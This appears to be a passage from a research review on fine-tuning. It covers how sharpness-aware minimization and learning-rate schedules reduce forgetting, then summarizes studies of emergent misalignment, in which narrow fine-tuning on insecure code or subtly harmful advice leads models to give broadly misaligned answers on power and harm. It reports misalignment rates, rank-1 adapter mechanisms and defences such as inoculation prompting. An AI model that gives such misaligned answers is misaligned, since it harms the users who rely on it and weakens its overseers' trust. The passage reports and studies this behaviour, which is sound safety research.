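A model with 60 million weights was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. At the same loss on code, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 if the model had been pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and by about 0.5 if it hadn't. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. It also remained between base models with equal pretraining loss, so it can't be explained just by SAM slowing the model's progress.

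Ordinary training with a higher peak learning rate, or with a shorter decline in the rate at the end, also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 5% of training worked best for later fine-tuning, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the best base model. This supports the view that the end of pretraining matters most for sensitivity.

Watts and colleagues then applied SAM to OLMo 2 1B only during its 50-billion-token mid-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less than one given the usual mid-training. Three of these researchers had also worked on the original overtraining paper, so Rofin's group provides more independent support for the role of sharpness. The experiments don't show whether SAM would help models with tens of billions of weights.

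### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those in the new data. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give misaligned answers to open questions about power, harm and society, an effect called emergent misalignment. This differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, because the fine-tuned model may still refuse a directly harmful request.

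Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with ordinary questions and subtly harmful answers. They used three narrow datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in extreme sports. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a very small change to the weights was enough to cause it. That change was a single rank-1 adapter, which alters one weight matrix $W$ like this:

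$$W x \;\rightarrow\; W x + b\,(a\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, and $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in fine-tuning. The adapter can only push the matrix's output forwards or backwards along $b$, whatever the prompt is about. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces a push towards harmful answers in general, that push will also affect prompts about other subjects unless $a$ responds only to medical prompts.

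The three datasets seem to have much the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 168 prompts from outside their training subjects, with eight answers to each. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports.

The researchers also measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of fixed misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. On ten held-out pairs, the average shifts for the three models were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, and in each model nine of the ten pairs shifted towards the misaligned answer. The fixed answers all came from the medical model, yet the other two models shifted towards them just as much. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that the models learned something broader than bad advice on one subject.

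A model's state before fine-tuning on harmful data also helps determine which questions it later answers in a misaligned way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal vectors for a test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version.

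Fine-tuning then shifted the internal vectors in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the test questions, as one would expect if an update on one example also affects how the model handles others that it processes similarly. Because these measurements compare the model only before and after fine-tuning, they can't show at which update its behaviour changed or whether the internal shift came first. Zhang and Weckauff's team also varied the learning schedule for one dataset, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong example.

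Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs didn't prevent the effect either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on each of Turner's three datasets. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence. All four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each dataset, including the one that had trained on those documents throughout. The effects of that pretraining had largely lasted through ordinary post-training and 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning.

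The defences that Tice and colleagues consider strongest act late in training. One is inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. The model can then learn to behave badly when asked, and is less likely to do so when the request is absent.
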